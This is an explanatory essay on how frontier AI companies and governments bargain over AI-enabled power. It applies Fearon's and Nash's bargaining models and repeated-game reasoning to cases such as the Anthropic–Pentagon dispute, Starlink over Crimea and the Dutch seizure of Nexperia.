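# Cooperation between companies and states over AI-enabled power

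## What does it mean for companies and states to bargain over AI power?

Bargaining over AI-enabled power means settling terms between the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and the governments that want to use, restrain or own it. Both sides have to do this because private companies lead the field. Frontier AI companies train models that are among the most capable in existence, and the best-known American ones are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Industry now produces over 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, and the makers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold their training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts.

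The US government spends far less on AI than private investors do. From 2013 to 2024 it spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants, by Stanford HAI's count, while private investment in American AI came to $285.9 billion in 2025 alone. The comparison is rough because contracts and grants leave out agencies' in-house work, but that spending would have to be very large to close the gap. Public funding and research drove earlier strategic technologies such as nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, as Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. With AI, firms make most of the decisions about what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a paper on global AI governance, describes this as a shift in power from public to private hands.

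AI affects matters that states usually regard as their own. Segal reports that US forces used Anthropic's model Claude in their operations in Iran. Spending on AI is also large enough to move a national economy. *AI's Political Impact*, a chapter of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, puts the expected AI spending of the biggest US cloud companies in 2026 at about 2% of GDP, close to the share spent on railroads in the 1860s. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that companies may use their own systems to win public support for continued development. It cites one case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked the company's critics.

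*The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) defines power between a company and a state as the ability of either one to influence, constrain or enable what the other does, by political, economic or technical means. AI-enabled power is the share of that ability that comes from having advanced AI or controlling the things it needs. A government without a frontier model therefore still has a good deal of AI-enabled power if it decides who may buy AI chips.

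A bargain is an arrangement in which a company and a government each give something up in return for something else. It may be a contract, a joint declaration or an unwritten understanding. A party's outside option is what it gets without a bargain, and the surplus is what the two gain together compared with their outside options. Suppose, for illustration, that a company would get 4 on its own and a government 3, and that together they could produce 10. The surplus is 3, and they bargain over how to divide it.

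### Five relations between a company and a state

Bargaining is one of at least five relations in which a company and a state can stand, and most real cases mix them.

In rivalry, each side tries to weaken the other and neither offers terms. Russia's 2022 ban on Facebook and Instagram as "extremist organizations" is close to a pure case.

Arm's-length regulation, which many companies see as hostile, differs from bargaining because the state writes general rules, applies them to every firm of a certain kind, and pays nothing for compliance. The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, bans those at the top, and imposes safety and transparency requirements on those in the middle. Companies can lobby before such a law passes and sue afterwards, but they do not negotiate their own version of it.

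Companies and states bargain over AI power when each offers something the other wants. In July 2025 Anthropic became the first frontier AI company with permission to run its models on classified US government networks, and the Pentagon accepted limits on their use for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to Fried's Hudson Institute report, *Who Governs the Machine?* Each side got something it could not easily have had otherwise, though the arrangement collapsed early the next year. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six company leaders signed on 29 September 2026, is a looser, voluntary bargain. The companies agree to monitor their models, set up internal oversight teams, bring in outside auditors and put a board committee in charge, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Their benefit is harder to identify, but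 seems to be largely that the government leaves them alone. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

Absorption means that the state takes over the company's important decisions, either by buying or seizing the company or by controlling it so thoroughly that ownership would add little. China is much closer to absorption than the United States is, but has not reached it. People often treat China as a case of absorption, and Bremmer (2025), in *The Technopolar Paradox*, writes that even the largest Chinese technology firms serve at the pleasure of President Xi Jinping, whoever formally owns them. That is probably too simple. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, from June 2026, instead describes China's approach as "state steering". Beijing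 can already use data rules, model registration, procurement and control over computing resources, so it has little need to seize laboratories, and a seized laboratory might lose the researchers who made it valuable.

At the far end, the company dominates the state. The usual historical example, which Singh and Reuel also use, is the British East India Company. By the 19th century, it had a private army and a governance structure, and it collected taxes. No AI company has comparable powers, and people disagree about whether AI could give a company that much power.

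*Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 essay by Cheng and Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis, describes a process in which a government gains control over AI companies one policy lever at a time, without full ownership. It lists thirteen sets of levers, including oversight of daily operations, limits on customers, share purchases and rules about personnel. Cheng and Katzke expect Washington to use total nationalization only as a last resort. One reader objected that a government frightened enough of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would get around the legal and economic obstacles. The reply was that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it, and that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control.

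The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term differently, reserving "hard" nationalization for outright ownership and "soft" for equity stakes or wealth-sharing partnerships. By that definition, a small, silent state shareholding counts as soft nationalization, but requiring a wholly private company to ask permission for every release may not. Cheng and Katzke's definition is more useful for thinking about bargains because it is based on control.

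Soft nationalization in this sense covers a range that begins with regulation, passes through bargaining and ends close to absorption. The Cairo Review divides this range into three stages. Governments first get visibility (reports, model evaluations, disclosure of large computing clusters), then conditional permission (a say over certain training runs and releases), then operational integration (classified versions, priority in a crisis, dependence on defense contracts). One way to judge how far along a company is would be whether it can still refuse and expect something in return for agreeing. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day process for companies to show the US government their models before release, but several AI executives reportedly believe that the government expects them to use it. If no company dares to decline, the arrangement is no longer much of a bargain.

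### Singh and Reuel's framework

Singh and Reuel argue against the idea that companies and states divide a fixed amount of power, so that one side's gain is the other's loss. A scale running from rivalry to absorption can give that impression. Singh and Reuel instead classify actions by whether a company or a state is acting and whether the action strengthens or weakens the other party, which gives four cases.

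Companies and states can weaken each other. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it declined to disclose the model's architecture, hardware, training compute or how it built the dataset, which left any public body that wanted to oversee the model with less information. The EU's AI Act weakens companies by raising their compliance costs and forcing them to disclose information.

A company can also strengthen a state. Singh and Reuel give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up whose R1 model, released in January 2025, came close to OpenAI's best at a fraction of the cost. Hundreds of Chinese products and government services now use its models, as do surveillance systems that collect biometric data and monitor social media. The company censors answers on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, and its success gave Beijing a symbol of self-reliance. States can help companies in turn. At the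 start of his second term, Trump repealed the Biden administration's executive order on AI safety, which removed checks that might have slowed development. Singh and Reuel also count the Stargate data-center venture as state help, but the announced $500 billion is private money, so the government mainly contributed its endorsement.

The framework establishes that the relation between companies and states need not be zero-sum, since DeepSeek and the Chinese state both came out of their dealings stronger. It is less useful for measuring how much stronger each became. Singh and Reuel admit that they have no measure of power, that their cases come almost entirely from the great powers, and that they often cannot distinguish a company that means to undermine a state from one whose platform merely lets others do so. Effects on power can also reverse over time. A company that helps a state with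 surveillance strengthens it at first, but the state may come to depend on the company's technology to govern at all.

Another gap in the framework is that it has only two players, the company and the state. Citizens, competitors and taxpayers appear only as things those two act on, so an exchange in which company and state strengthen each other looks like a success regardless of its effect on anyone else.

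### Sovereignty and force

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, gives the boldest account of how strong the companies' position is. In a 2021 essay, he argued that a handful of technology companies had come to exercise a form of sovereignty over digital space. They write the code, own the servers and set the rules there, and they responded to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 without any government telling them to. He called the resulting order "technopolar", by analogy with a bipolar or multipolar world.

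Bremmer's favorite example is Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which kept Ukraine online after the Russian invasion of February 2022. Months later, Ukraine asked for coverage over Russian-occupied Crimea so that it could attack Russian naval vessels with submarine drones. Musk refused, saying he feared escalation. His refusal stopped the operation, and according to Bremmer, even the Pentagon's appeals on Ukraine's behalf did not change his mind. Bremmer thinks AI makes states' dependence on companies worse, because only a few firms have the computing power, data and engineers to build the strongest systems, and only they know most of what those systems can do.

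Critics answered that he had mistaken wealth and reach for sovereignty. States hold what the sociologist Max Weber called the monopoly over the legitimate use of force, and companies exist inside a legal order that this monopoly upholds. Stephen Walt, a Harvard scholar of international relations, wrote in *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) that governments grant companies limited liability and legal personhood, and that the Chinese company Huawei suddenly could not buy the chips it needed because a government had blocked the sale. Drezner, in *"Technopolarity" Is Not a Thing*, added evidence from the following year. China's government had asserted control over TikTok to prevent its sale to an American firm, and Washington had restricted chip exports to China against the interests of firms such as Apple and Intel. Drezner remarked that capital depends on the state too, though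 Marxists like to emphasize the state's dependence on capital.

The critics have the stronger argument on the narrow question of sovereignty, because a sovereign does not need a license to export its main product. Bremmer himself had changed his position by 2025. He now says that in China the state has settled the matter, and that in the United States some technology leaders have stopped trying to escape the state and are trying to capture it, which they would have little reason to do if it no longer mattered.

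Walt and Drezner show that a determined government can usually beat a company in the end, but the company can still have leverage before then. Ukraine needed coverage that night, from a supplier outside its jurisdiction. A government can have every legal power and still have no substitute ready when a company declines. Companies do their bargaining in those periods, which may last for months.

### What each side holds

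The table sets out the main instruments. The speeds and costs are rough judgements.

| Holder | Instrument | How quickly it works | What it costs the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Withholding or suspending a model | Hours to days | Income, and a reputation as an unreliable supplier |
| Company | Staff and their knowledge | At once, since officials often need the explanation | Little, though staff may refuse work themselves |
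| Company | Computing power | Quick to redirect, years to build | Very large sums up front |
| Company | Relocating | Slow | Modest before it builds, severe afterwards |
| State | Export controls | Days | Trust among allies and foreign customers |
| State | Procurement | Days to cancel, months to replace | Loss of the tool |
| State | Energy and land permits | Quick to refuse, slow to grant | Investment that goes elsewhere |
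| State | Secrets and access to classified work | Weeks or months | Risk of leaks |
| State | Courts | Months to years | Judges may rule against the government |
| State | Taxation | Usually needs a new law | Investors who leave or demand better terms |
| State | Force, including seizure | Quick to order, slow to make work | Compensation, lawsuits, departing staff |

Withholding its technology is the fastest way for a company to put pressure on a state, and the one that most alarms armed forces. In Fried's reading, the Pentagon sees a supplier that reserves the right to suspend service in a crisis as an operational weakness, however good its reasons. Soldiers and officials usually use a model through a larger system that a contractor with a security clearance has built around it, and *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that a change of policy at the AI company disrupts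 the whole chain from developer to user. Employees can also press a company to withhold its technology, as when Google pulled out of Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program, in 2018 after its employees protested.

Threatening to relocate serves a company better than actually relocating. Switching suppliers is expensive throughout the AI industry, so *AI's Political Impact* argues that the possibility of a company's withdrawal influences a government even if nobody mentions it. The company loses this leverage once it builds a data center, because the data center cannot be moved and the host government can then raise taxes, reopen the terms for land and power, or impose new data rules. Economists call this the obsolescing bargain, a deal whose terms turn against the investor after the investment. Companies anticipate this and ask for protection before they build. India has promised foreign cloud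 and data-center operators a tax holiday until 2047, in effect giving up one of the state's bargaining tools for two decades to attract data centers.

The government's export controls have worked surprisingly fast. An order in June 2026 made two Anthropic models unavailable to users everywhere by the next morning, Fried writes. The order also had a downside, since a French government advisory council described it as the arrival of the "kill switch" that Europeans had long feared. Procurement is slower than it looks. When Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, he gave most of them six months. Permits may become more valuable with time, because data centers will use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, more than double the earlier level, according to an International Energy Agency projection that Singh and Reuel cite.

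Seizure is the most burdensome option for a government. The Cairo Review lists compensation, liability, intellectual property, antitrust and constitutional law among the questions a takeover would raise. The companies have also tied their models to cloud contracts, chip purchases and consumer products, which the government would have to separate from the models or run itself. Some of the parent companies have market values above $1 trillion.

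Nearly all the quick instruments in the inventory stop something. Within days, a company can cut off a service, and a government can block a sale, cancel a contract or refuse a permit. But to get a better model or a new power line, each side needs the other's willing effort over years. Force and refusal are poor ways to get that effort, so companies and states bargain for it.

### Whom a bargain serves

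Two parties can both gain from a bargain that leaves everyone else worse off. In the invented example above, the company and the government share a surplus of 3. If the same deal causes harms worth 5 to taxpayers, rival firms or people under surveillance, society loses 2 overall, even though both parties would make the deal again.

*AI's Political Impact* warns of arrangements that are "too cooperative", in which public contracts go to well-connected firms and the firms help extend the state's power over its citizens. Its example is Indonesia's Temporary National Data Center. Investigators found that a small group of officials had rigged the tender in favor of Lintasarta in return for kickbacks, at an estimated cost to the state of 140.8 billion rupiah. These officials were caught, but where such conduct goes unpunished, it can become normal. The chapter cites research from several countries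 in which politically connected firms tended to survive, while industries with many of them grew more slowly and were less productive.

A bargain serves the public when its surplus comes from something new, such as a safer release or a better public service, and that gain exceeds what outsiders lose. It serves only the two parties when the surplus comes out of other people's money or rights. The distinction is often hard to apply because the parties have every reason to present the second kind of bargain as the first. That is why accountability matters, meaning the duty of those with power to explain its use to others who can impose consequences. Without it, capture is more likely, in which a public body comes to serve the interests of a company it deals with, or a company comes to serve the interests of those in office.

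An elected government has a better claim than a company to speak for the public, but that claim is only as strong as the ability of voters, courts and legislators to find out what the government has agreed to. CFR's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* notes that in a constitutional republic the people have given the state an effective monopoly on violence and left it to the democratic process to decide how the state uses it. No one elected an AI company's board. Segal therefore wants American policymakers to build strong relations with the companies and warns against politicizing those relations. Bremmer sees the same closeness as a "hybrid Leviathan", in which public institutions come to serve a narrow technological elite. Chatham House, a British think tank, has a milder worry, that armed forces and technology companies could grow into a mutually dependent "tech–industrial complex".

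Anthropic's Mythos model shows how a single arrangement can include one use that benefits the public and another whose public benefit is hard to judge. The model is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, so the company kept it from general release, gave it to selected technology firms and organizations responsible for critical software, and offered to help the US government defend against the risks. Anyone who uses a bank or a hospital stands to benefit from that. The Cairo Review also notes reports from June 2026 that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks, presumably for future attacks. This may serve the American public as well, but outsiders have no good way to judge because the work is secret.

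Government requests for personal data held by technology companies are a more familiar example of the same difficulty. Some of these requests have sound security or law-enforcement reasons. According to *AI's Political Impact*, the practice stays within bounds ultimately because companies push back against overreach and governments use their access sparingly. This restraint can end with a change of corporate policy or of government.

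## When does a bargain beat a fight for both sides?

When both sides would lose lives or money by fighting, there is almost always a deal they would both prefer, but it can be hard to find and stick to. Fearon (1995) made this argument about war in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, where he asked why states ever fight when both lose lives and money. However a war ends, both sides would have done better to agree on the same outcome beforehand and avoid those losses. Each side's expectation of gain therefore doesn't explain the war, because a deal could have given each of them more.

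Fearon gives the example of two people who can share $100 if they agree on how to split it. They can instead fight for the whole sum, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, minus the $20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. Fearon calls this set of splits the bargaining range.

Fearon wrote about states, and the two players in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) are also states, the United States and China. A company and a government rarely go to war, so applying the argument to them requires a different definition of a fight.

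### What a fight looks like

A fight here means any attempt by one side to get its way without the other's consent, with losses on both sides. The main forms are litigation, blacklisting, seizure, relocation and refusal to supply.

Litigation and blacklisting can be fairly cheap for a large company. Anthropic sued over President Trump's order that federal agencies stop using its technology. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the Pentagon contract at stake was worth up to $200 million, while the company's annualized revenue was $14 billion in February 2026 and passed $47 billion in May. The direct loss is small by comparison, though Anthropic says the harm is irreparable, and it could also lose customers who do government work.

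Seizing control of a company does far more damage than bargaining with it. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and electronics. Although it is not an AI company, it is a recent case of a Western government taking control powers over a technology firm. In September 2025 the Dutch economics minister invoked a law that nobody had used since 1952, citing improper transfers of technology and money abroad. The order let him block or reverse the company's decisions while production continued (Dutch government, 2025). China then banned exports of Nexperia's chips, and the minister suspended his order after seven weeks. In separate proceedings, a Dutch court took control of the company away from Wingtech. Wingtech's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than 90% lower than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million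 in Nexperia assets*.

A company can move abroad and still not escape its home government's control. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI start-up Manus moved its office from Beijing to Singapore in July 2025, and that Meta announced in December that it was buying the firm. The Chinese government barred two of the founders from leaving the country. According to The Next Web (2026), China ordered the sale undone in April 2026, although the headquarters and key staff were already in Singapore.

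Refusal to supply, as with Starlink over Crimea, costs the company mainly its reputation as a reliable supplier.

The two sides can also part without a fight. Harris and Cho write that by May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with xAI, Google and six other technology companies to use their products on classified systems, so it had other suppliers. When a side would do better by parting than by fighting, parting is the alternative that a bargain has to beat. Fearon's model fits best when one side cannot accept a split, perhaps because a government depends on a company's model or fears what the company might do with it.

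### A worked example

Suppose a company and a state both want control of an AI system, and control is worth 100. If they fight, the state has a 0.7 chance of winning all of it. The fight costs the state 15 and the company 10.

The state expects 0.7 × 100 − 15 = 55 from fighting, and the company expects 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20. Those add up to 75, so a fight destroys 25 of the 100. Any split that gives the state between 55 and 80 leaves both sides better off than fighting. The state would rather fight if its share is below 55, and the company would rather fight if the state's share is above 80.

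In general, if *p* is the state's chance of winning and the costs are fractions of the stake, the range runs from *p* minus the state's cost to *p* plus the company's cost. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so a change in *p* shifts the range without changing its width. If the state's chance rose to 0.9, the range would run from 75 to 100 and would still be 25 wide. A weak company therefore gets worse terms than a strong one, but the surplus from avoiding a fight is just as large.

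The costs of fighting matter only relative to the stake. If control of the system became worth 200 and the costs stayed the same, the range of bargains that both sides prefer to a fight would be smaller relative to the stake. That is a reason to expect more fights as AI becomes more valuable, unless the costs of fighting rise too. It may also help explain why the Pentagon and Anthropic fought. The company could afford to lose the contract, and both sides thought something much larger was at stake.

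### Dividing the surplus

The bargaining range contains many possible deals, and Fearon's argument does not determine which one the two sides should choose. The mathematician John Nash had already proposed a way to choose in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He imagined two rational bargainers who are equally skilled and know each other's preferences, and set out conditions that a reasonable solution should meet. The bargainers should not settle on a deal if another would be better for both. If their positions are symmetrical, they should gain equally. Removing options they would not have chosen should not change the deal, and neither should changing the units in which each measures benefits.

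Nash proved that only one solution meets all these conditions, which is the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. Call the state's share *x*. The state gains *x* − 55, and the company, which receives 100 − *x* and would otherwise expect 20, gains 80 − *x*. The product is

(*x* − 55)(80 − *x*) = −*x*² + 135*x* − 4,400,

which is largest at *x* = 135/2 = 67.5. The state therefore gets 67.5 and the company 32.5. Each gains 12.5, and the product is 156.25. A split of 60 to 40 would give gains of 5 and 20, with a product of only 100. When both sides value money in the same way, Nash's solution always gives them equal gains, so there is a shortcut: halve the surplus of 25 and add one half to each side's outside option.

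Both sides gain equally from the bargain, but the state's share is more than twice the company's because the state would do better in a fight. Each side therefore has a reason to improve its own outside option or worsen the other's. Suppose the state raises the company's cost of fighting from 10 to 30. The company then expects nothing from a fight, and the Nash split moves to 77.5 for the state and 22.5 for the company without a fight. Threats often have this purpose. *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War* (Rinehart, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms or face one of three penalties: cancellation of its contract, a supply chain risk designation (a finding that bars a supplier's products from specified government work), or compulsion under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private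 industry for national defense.

Nash's 1950 paper covers only cases in which neither side can hurt the other without the other's consent, and he added threats in 1953. The even split is more useful as a benchmark than as a forecast. Experiments with real bargainers have not consistently supported Nash's solution or its main rivals, and a company that dislikes risk more than the government does will usually get less than half of the surplus.

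### When each side expects to win

Suppose the company puts the state's chance of winning at 0.4 instead of 0.7. It expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from a fight and will not take less. The state still wants at least 55. Their minimum demands add up to 105, but there is only 100 to share, so they fight. In this example, they can disagree about the state's chance by up to 25 percentage points, the same as their combined costs, before there is no bargain both would accept.

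Fearon argues that two fully rational parties with the same information would reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, at least one must know something the other does not. A company may know how badly its model would work without its engineers, or how many customers would stay through a long dispute. A government knows how far it is willing to go and which of its secret operations use the model.

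The company and the government could in principle tell each other how strong their positions are, but each has a reason to bluff. A company with a weak case will say that its case is strong, so the government learns little from the claim. Proving a claim may also reveal too much. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes this problem in arms control, where inspectors who check for one kind of weapon may learn about others. If the Pentagon opened its systems to show how it used Claude, it would risk exposing secrets. It might also weaken its bargaining position, since by Rinehart's account the operation in Iran depended heavily on Anthropic's technology.

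Uncertainty can make a fight likely even when neither side is overconfident. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes a trade-off between risk and return, which a variant of the example illustrates. The state makes one final offer to a company without knowing whether the company has a 0.3 chance of winning a fight (weak) or a 0.6 chance (strong). A weak company will accept 20, but a strong one will accept nothing below 50.

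If the state offers 50, it keeps 50 and is certain to avoid a fight. If it offers 20, it keeps 80 when the company is weak, but a strong company will fight, leaving the state with an expected 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25. Suppose the state thinks there is a 60% chance that the company is weak. The low offer is then worth 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 25 = 58 on average, more than the 50 it would keep with the high offer. A rational state therefore makes the low offer and accepts a 40% risk of a fight. Ordinary sales have a similar problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites a classic result by the economists Myerson and Satterthwaite showing that when a buyer and a seller don't know how much the other values a good, nothing can guarantee that they will make every trade that would benefit both.

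Private information probably only partly explains why disputes go to court, because both sides read the same statutes. Two American courts reached opposite conclusions about Anthropic's designations in 2026, largely because one of the two laws required the government to show a bad motive and the other, in the second court's reading, did not, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The appeals court divided two to one. Competent lawyers on both sides could have expected to win. Fearon would attribute this to the limits of human reasoning in a complicated world, which his theory leaves out. If the two sides disagree because of secrets, they need a safe way to share them, but if they disagree about the law, a neutral opinion or an early ruling on a test case would help more.

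Powell adds that private information explains long fights poorly, since the parties learn about each other as they fight. In November 2026, more than a year after the Dutch intervention, Nexperia was suing its owner, Wingtech, for damages that Wingtech puts at $2 billion, according to Reuters' *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*. By then the two must have known a good deal about each other. The theory also cannot predict which disputes will become fights, even short ones. *War Is in the Error Term*, a response to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads.

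### When the stake cannot be split

Some stakes seem impossible to divide. Suppose the company and the state disagree about who has the final say over a military use of the model. If the state has it, the company gets 0 and would rather fight for its expected 20. If the company has it, the state gets 0 and would rather fight for its expected 55. Neither outcome lies in the bargaining range, and no compromise between them is available.

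In theory, a side payment solves this. If the state takes the final say and gives the company something else worth between 20 and 45, both do better than in a fight. A payment of 32.5 produces the Nash split. States have settled larger matters with money. Fearon mentions that the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and that President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war over it.

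A $200 million contract is a weak side payment for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. Linking issues looks more promising. A government can offer power permits, access to classified work or protection from lawsuits, and a company can offer engineers, early access or research. According to The Decoder, Anthropic did not reject autonomous weapons in principle and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. The Pentagon might have accepted restrictions now in return for Anthropic's help toward lifting them later. Rinehart thinks the Pentagon hurt itself by rejecting joint research and evaluation, because it wanted broader rights over a technology it did not understand well enough.

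A linked deal can also make the stake larger. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, point out that one user of an AI model does not generally prevent another from using it. They are writing about countries, but a company and a government can also both use a model, though they cannot both have the final say over the same decision. If working together raised the total from 100 to 120, the surplus would grow from 25 to 45, and the Nash split would be 77.5 and 42.5.

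A company and a state can still divide control over AI by type of use. Anthropic's two limits, on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, left the Pentagon to decide about all other uses. The two sides could also agree on a time limit or a joint review of disputed cases. Fearon suspects that most issues that seem indivisible could be divided in principle, but that politics prevents the compromise. In 1870, France and Prussia went to war after a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne. The two candidates could in theory have taken turns, but no one would have accepted this. According to Rinehart, the Pentagon held that the state, not a company's values, should determine lawful military use. Someone who holds that view would object to a single company-imposed limit almost as much as to many.

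Powell goes further than Fearon and argues that indivisibility is never the real obstacle. The two sides could draw lots, with a 0.7 chance that the state gets the final say. That is worth 70 to the state and 30 to the company, compared with 55 and 20 from a fight with the same odds. No defense secretary would draw lots over weapons policy, but binding arbitration works in much the same way, and companies use it with each other to avoid the cost of going to court. The loser has to accept the result, so Powell treats indivisibility as a commitment problem. Unlike two warring states, a company and its own government have courts that can bind them both, although the government also has a large part in writing the law. The prospect of repeated dealings may also help hold both sides to the result.

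### Who decides and who pays

The example treats the state and the company as single actors, but neither is one. Fearon deliberately set aside wars in which leaders enjoy the benefits and other people bear the costs, though he thought such cases very important in practice. Suppose the official who decides for the state will bear only 5 of its 15 in costs and will gain political standing worth 20 by being seen to fight. The fight is then worth 70 − 5 + 20 = 85 to that official. The company will concede at most 80, so there is no deal, even though a deal would leave the state as a whole better off. Powell describes a related case, in which a country goes to war because its factions cannot commit to a division of power at home.

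The American government was divided during the Anthropic dispute. The Decoder reports that President Trump had written a post ordering agencies to drop the company and published it while negotiators were still talking. By April, Rinehart writes, the White House was looking for ways to bring Anthropic back. Policy can also change from one administration to the next. *Architecture Without an Architect* recounts that the Biden administration put export controls on the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of some advanced closed models in January 2025, and that the next administration declined to enforce the rule. Companies can split too. Nexperia's Chinese units stopped obeying the Dutch headquarters in October 2025, so a government that reached a deal with the headquarters could not have counted on half the company to carry it out.

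Principle is harder to fit into the model. Rosen (2026) describes how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, insisted on keeping both of his red lines through intensive negotiations. Adding principle to the example as a loss from giving way makes the theory too easy to defend, because a large enough loss will explain any refusal after the fact. It is more useful to ask whether Amodei would have relaxed either red line in exchange for something. There was something to trade if he would have accepted some use of autonomous weapons after enough testing, but no side payment could have helped if he would not have accepted domestic surveillance on any terms.

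A side can also gain from fighting, whereas Fearon's result requires that both sides lose something by it. Harris and Cho write that Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after the government's order. Some users reportedly uninstalled ChatGPT because OpenAI had made a deal with the Pentagon. If a reputation for standing firm is worth 30 to the company, a fight is worth 50 to it instead of 20. The two sides' minimum demands then add up to 105 again, even though they agree about who would win. A government may likewise value a reputation for not letting suppliers dictate terms.

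Disputes between companies and states often harm outsiders. Honda estimated that a semiconductor shortage would cost it 150 billion yen, roughly $1 billion, according to Jiji Press' *Honda Lowers Full-Year Profit Forecast* (2025), and World Auto Forum's *Honda cuts annual operating profit outlook on EV cost hit* traces the loss to Nexperia. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that federal contractors that rely on Anthropic's models face legal risk and disruption from a dispute they had no part in. Seventeen former national security officials warned in a court filing that other AI developers may also become more reluctant to restrict how customers use their models, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. If the company and the state together lose 25 from a fight and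 outsiders lose another 20, the total loss is 45, but the two sides consider only their own 25. They will therefore sometimes fight when everyone together would have gained by paying them to stop.

Outsiders can also gain from a fight. In August 2026 the district court in California held that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, including its right to free speech. Other companies that criticize a government customer can now cite that ruling, which would not exist if the two sides had settled in February.

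## What would keep either side from breaking the bargain?

A government can break a bargain by changing the law that its promise rests on, and a company can do so by retraining its model, rewriting its terms of use or withdrawing the product. Both face a commitment problem, meaning that a party cannot make a believable promise because it will later gain by breaking it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that even a company that sincerely wants to maintain its safety standards may later face pressure from shareholders to cut corners. Others will believe its promise only if they expect keeping it to remain in the company's interest.

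### Repeated dealings

Suppose a company and a government deal with each other every year. While both keep the bargain, each gets 6 a year. Either can break it and get 10 that year, but the other then stops cooperating, and each gets 2 a year from then on. Both value a payoff now more than the same payoff later. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of 1 received next year, so if δ is 0.8, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 8 today.

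Keeping the bargain is worth 6 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 6/(1 − δ), and breaking it is worth 10 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good if

6/(1 − δ) ≥ 10 + 2δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides of the inequality by 1 − δ gives 6 ≥ 10 − 8δ, so the bargain holds only if δ, the discount factor, is at least 0.5. A side that breaks the bargain gains 4 this year and loses 4 in every later year. With a discount factor of 0.5, those later losses are worth 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 today, which equals the gain.

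The relationship may also end for reasons that neither side controls. Suppose this happens with some probability each year, and that both sides then get nothing more, however they behaved before. Each side must then multiply its discount factor by the chance that the relationship survives the year. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 30% chance of an ending, the result is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and both sides still do better by cooperating. With a 50% chance, the result is 0.45, and both do better by breaking the bargain. The switch happens when the chance of an ending is about 44%.

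In the United States, an election can end the relationship. President Trump, for example, repealed the Biden administration's order on AI safety, which had required companies to share safety details about powerful models with the government. An official who expects to leave office next year has little reason to give up a gain now for benefits that will go to a successor, and the same is true of a chief executive whom the board may replace. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses a similar difficulty between rival states, called the type shift problem, in which a government may prove its own good intentions today but cannot prove those of the people who will hold office later.

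In theory, a bargain is harder to sustain with a known end date than with an uncertain one. If both sides know which year is the last, neither has anything to lose by breaking the bargain that year. Neither can then expect a reward for keeping it the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Few officials reason back that far, but a deal that everyone expects to lapse with the current administration will probably weaken well before then.

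An expected leap in AI can undermine cooperation in two ways. One side may think it will soon not need the other, which shortens the relationship. The leap may also increase the gain from breaking the bargain. If that gain were 20 instead of 10, cooperation would hold only with a discount factor of at least 14/18 (about 0.78). With a discount factor of 0.9, a 15% yearly chance that the relationship ends would then be too high to sustain cooperation.

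The calculation shows only that cooperation can last. Mutual betrayal is also stable, since a side that expects the other to cheat has no reason to cooperate. For cooperation to last, each side must also be able to tell when the other has broken the deal.

### Hold-up and the obsolescing bargain

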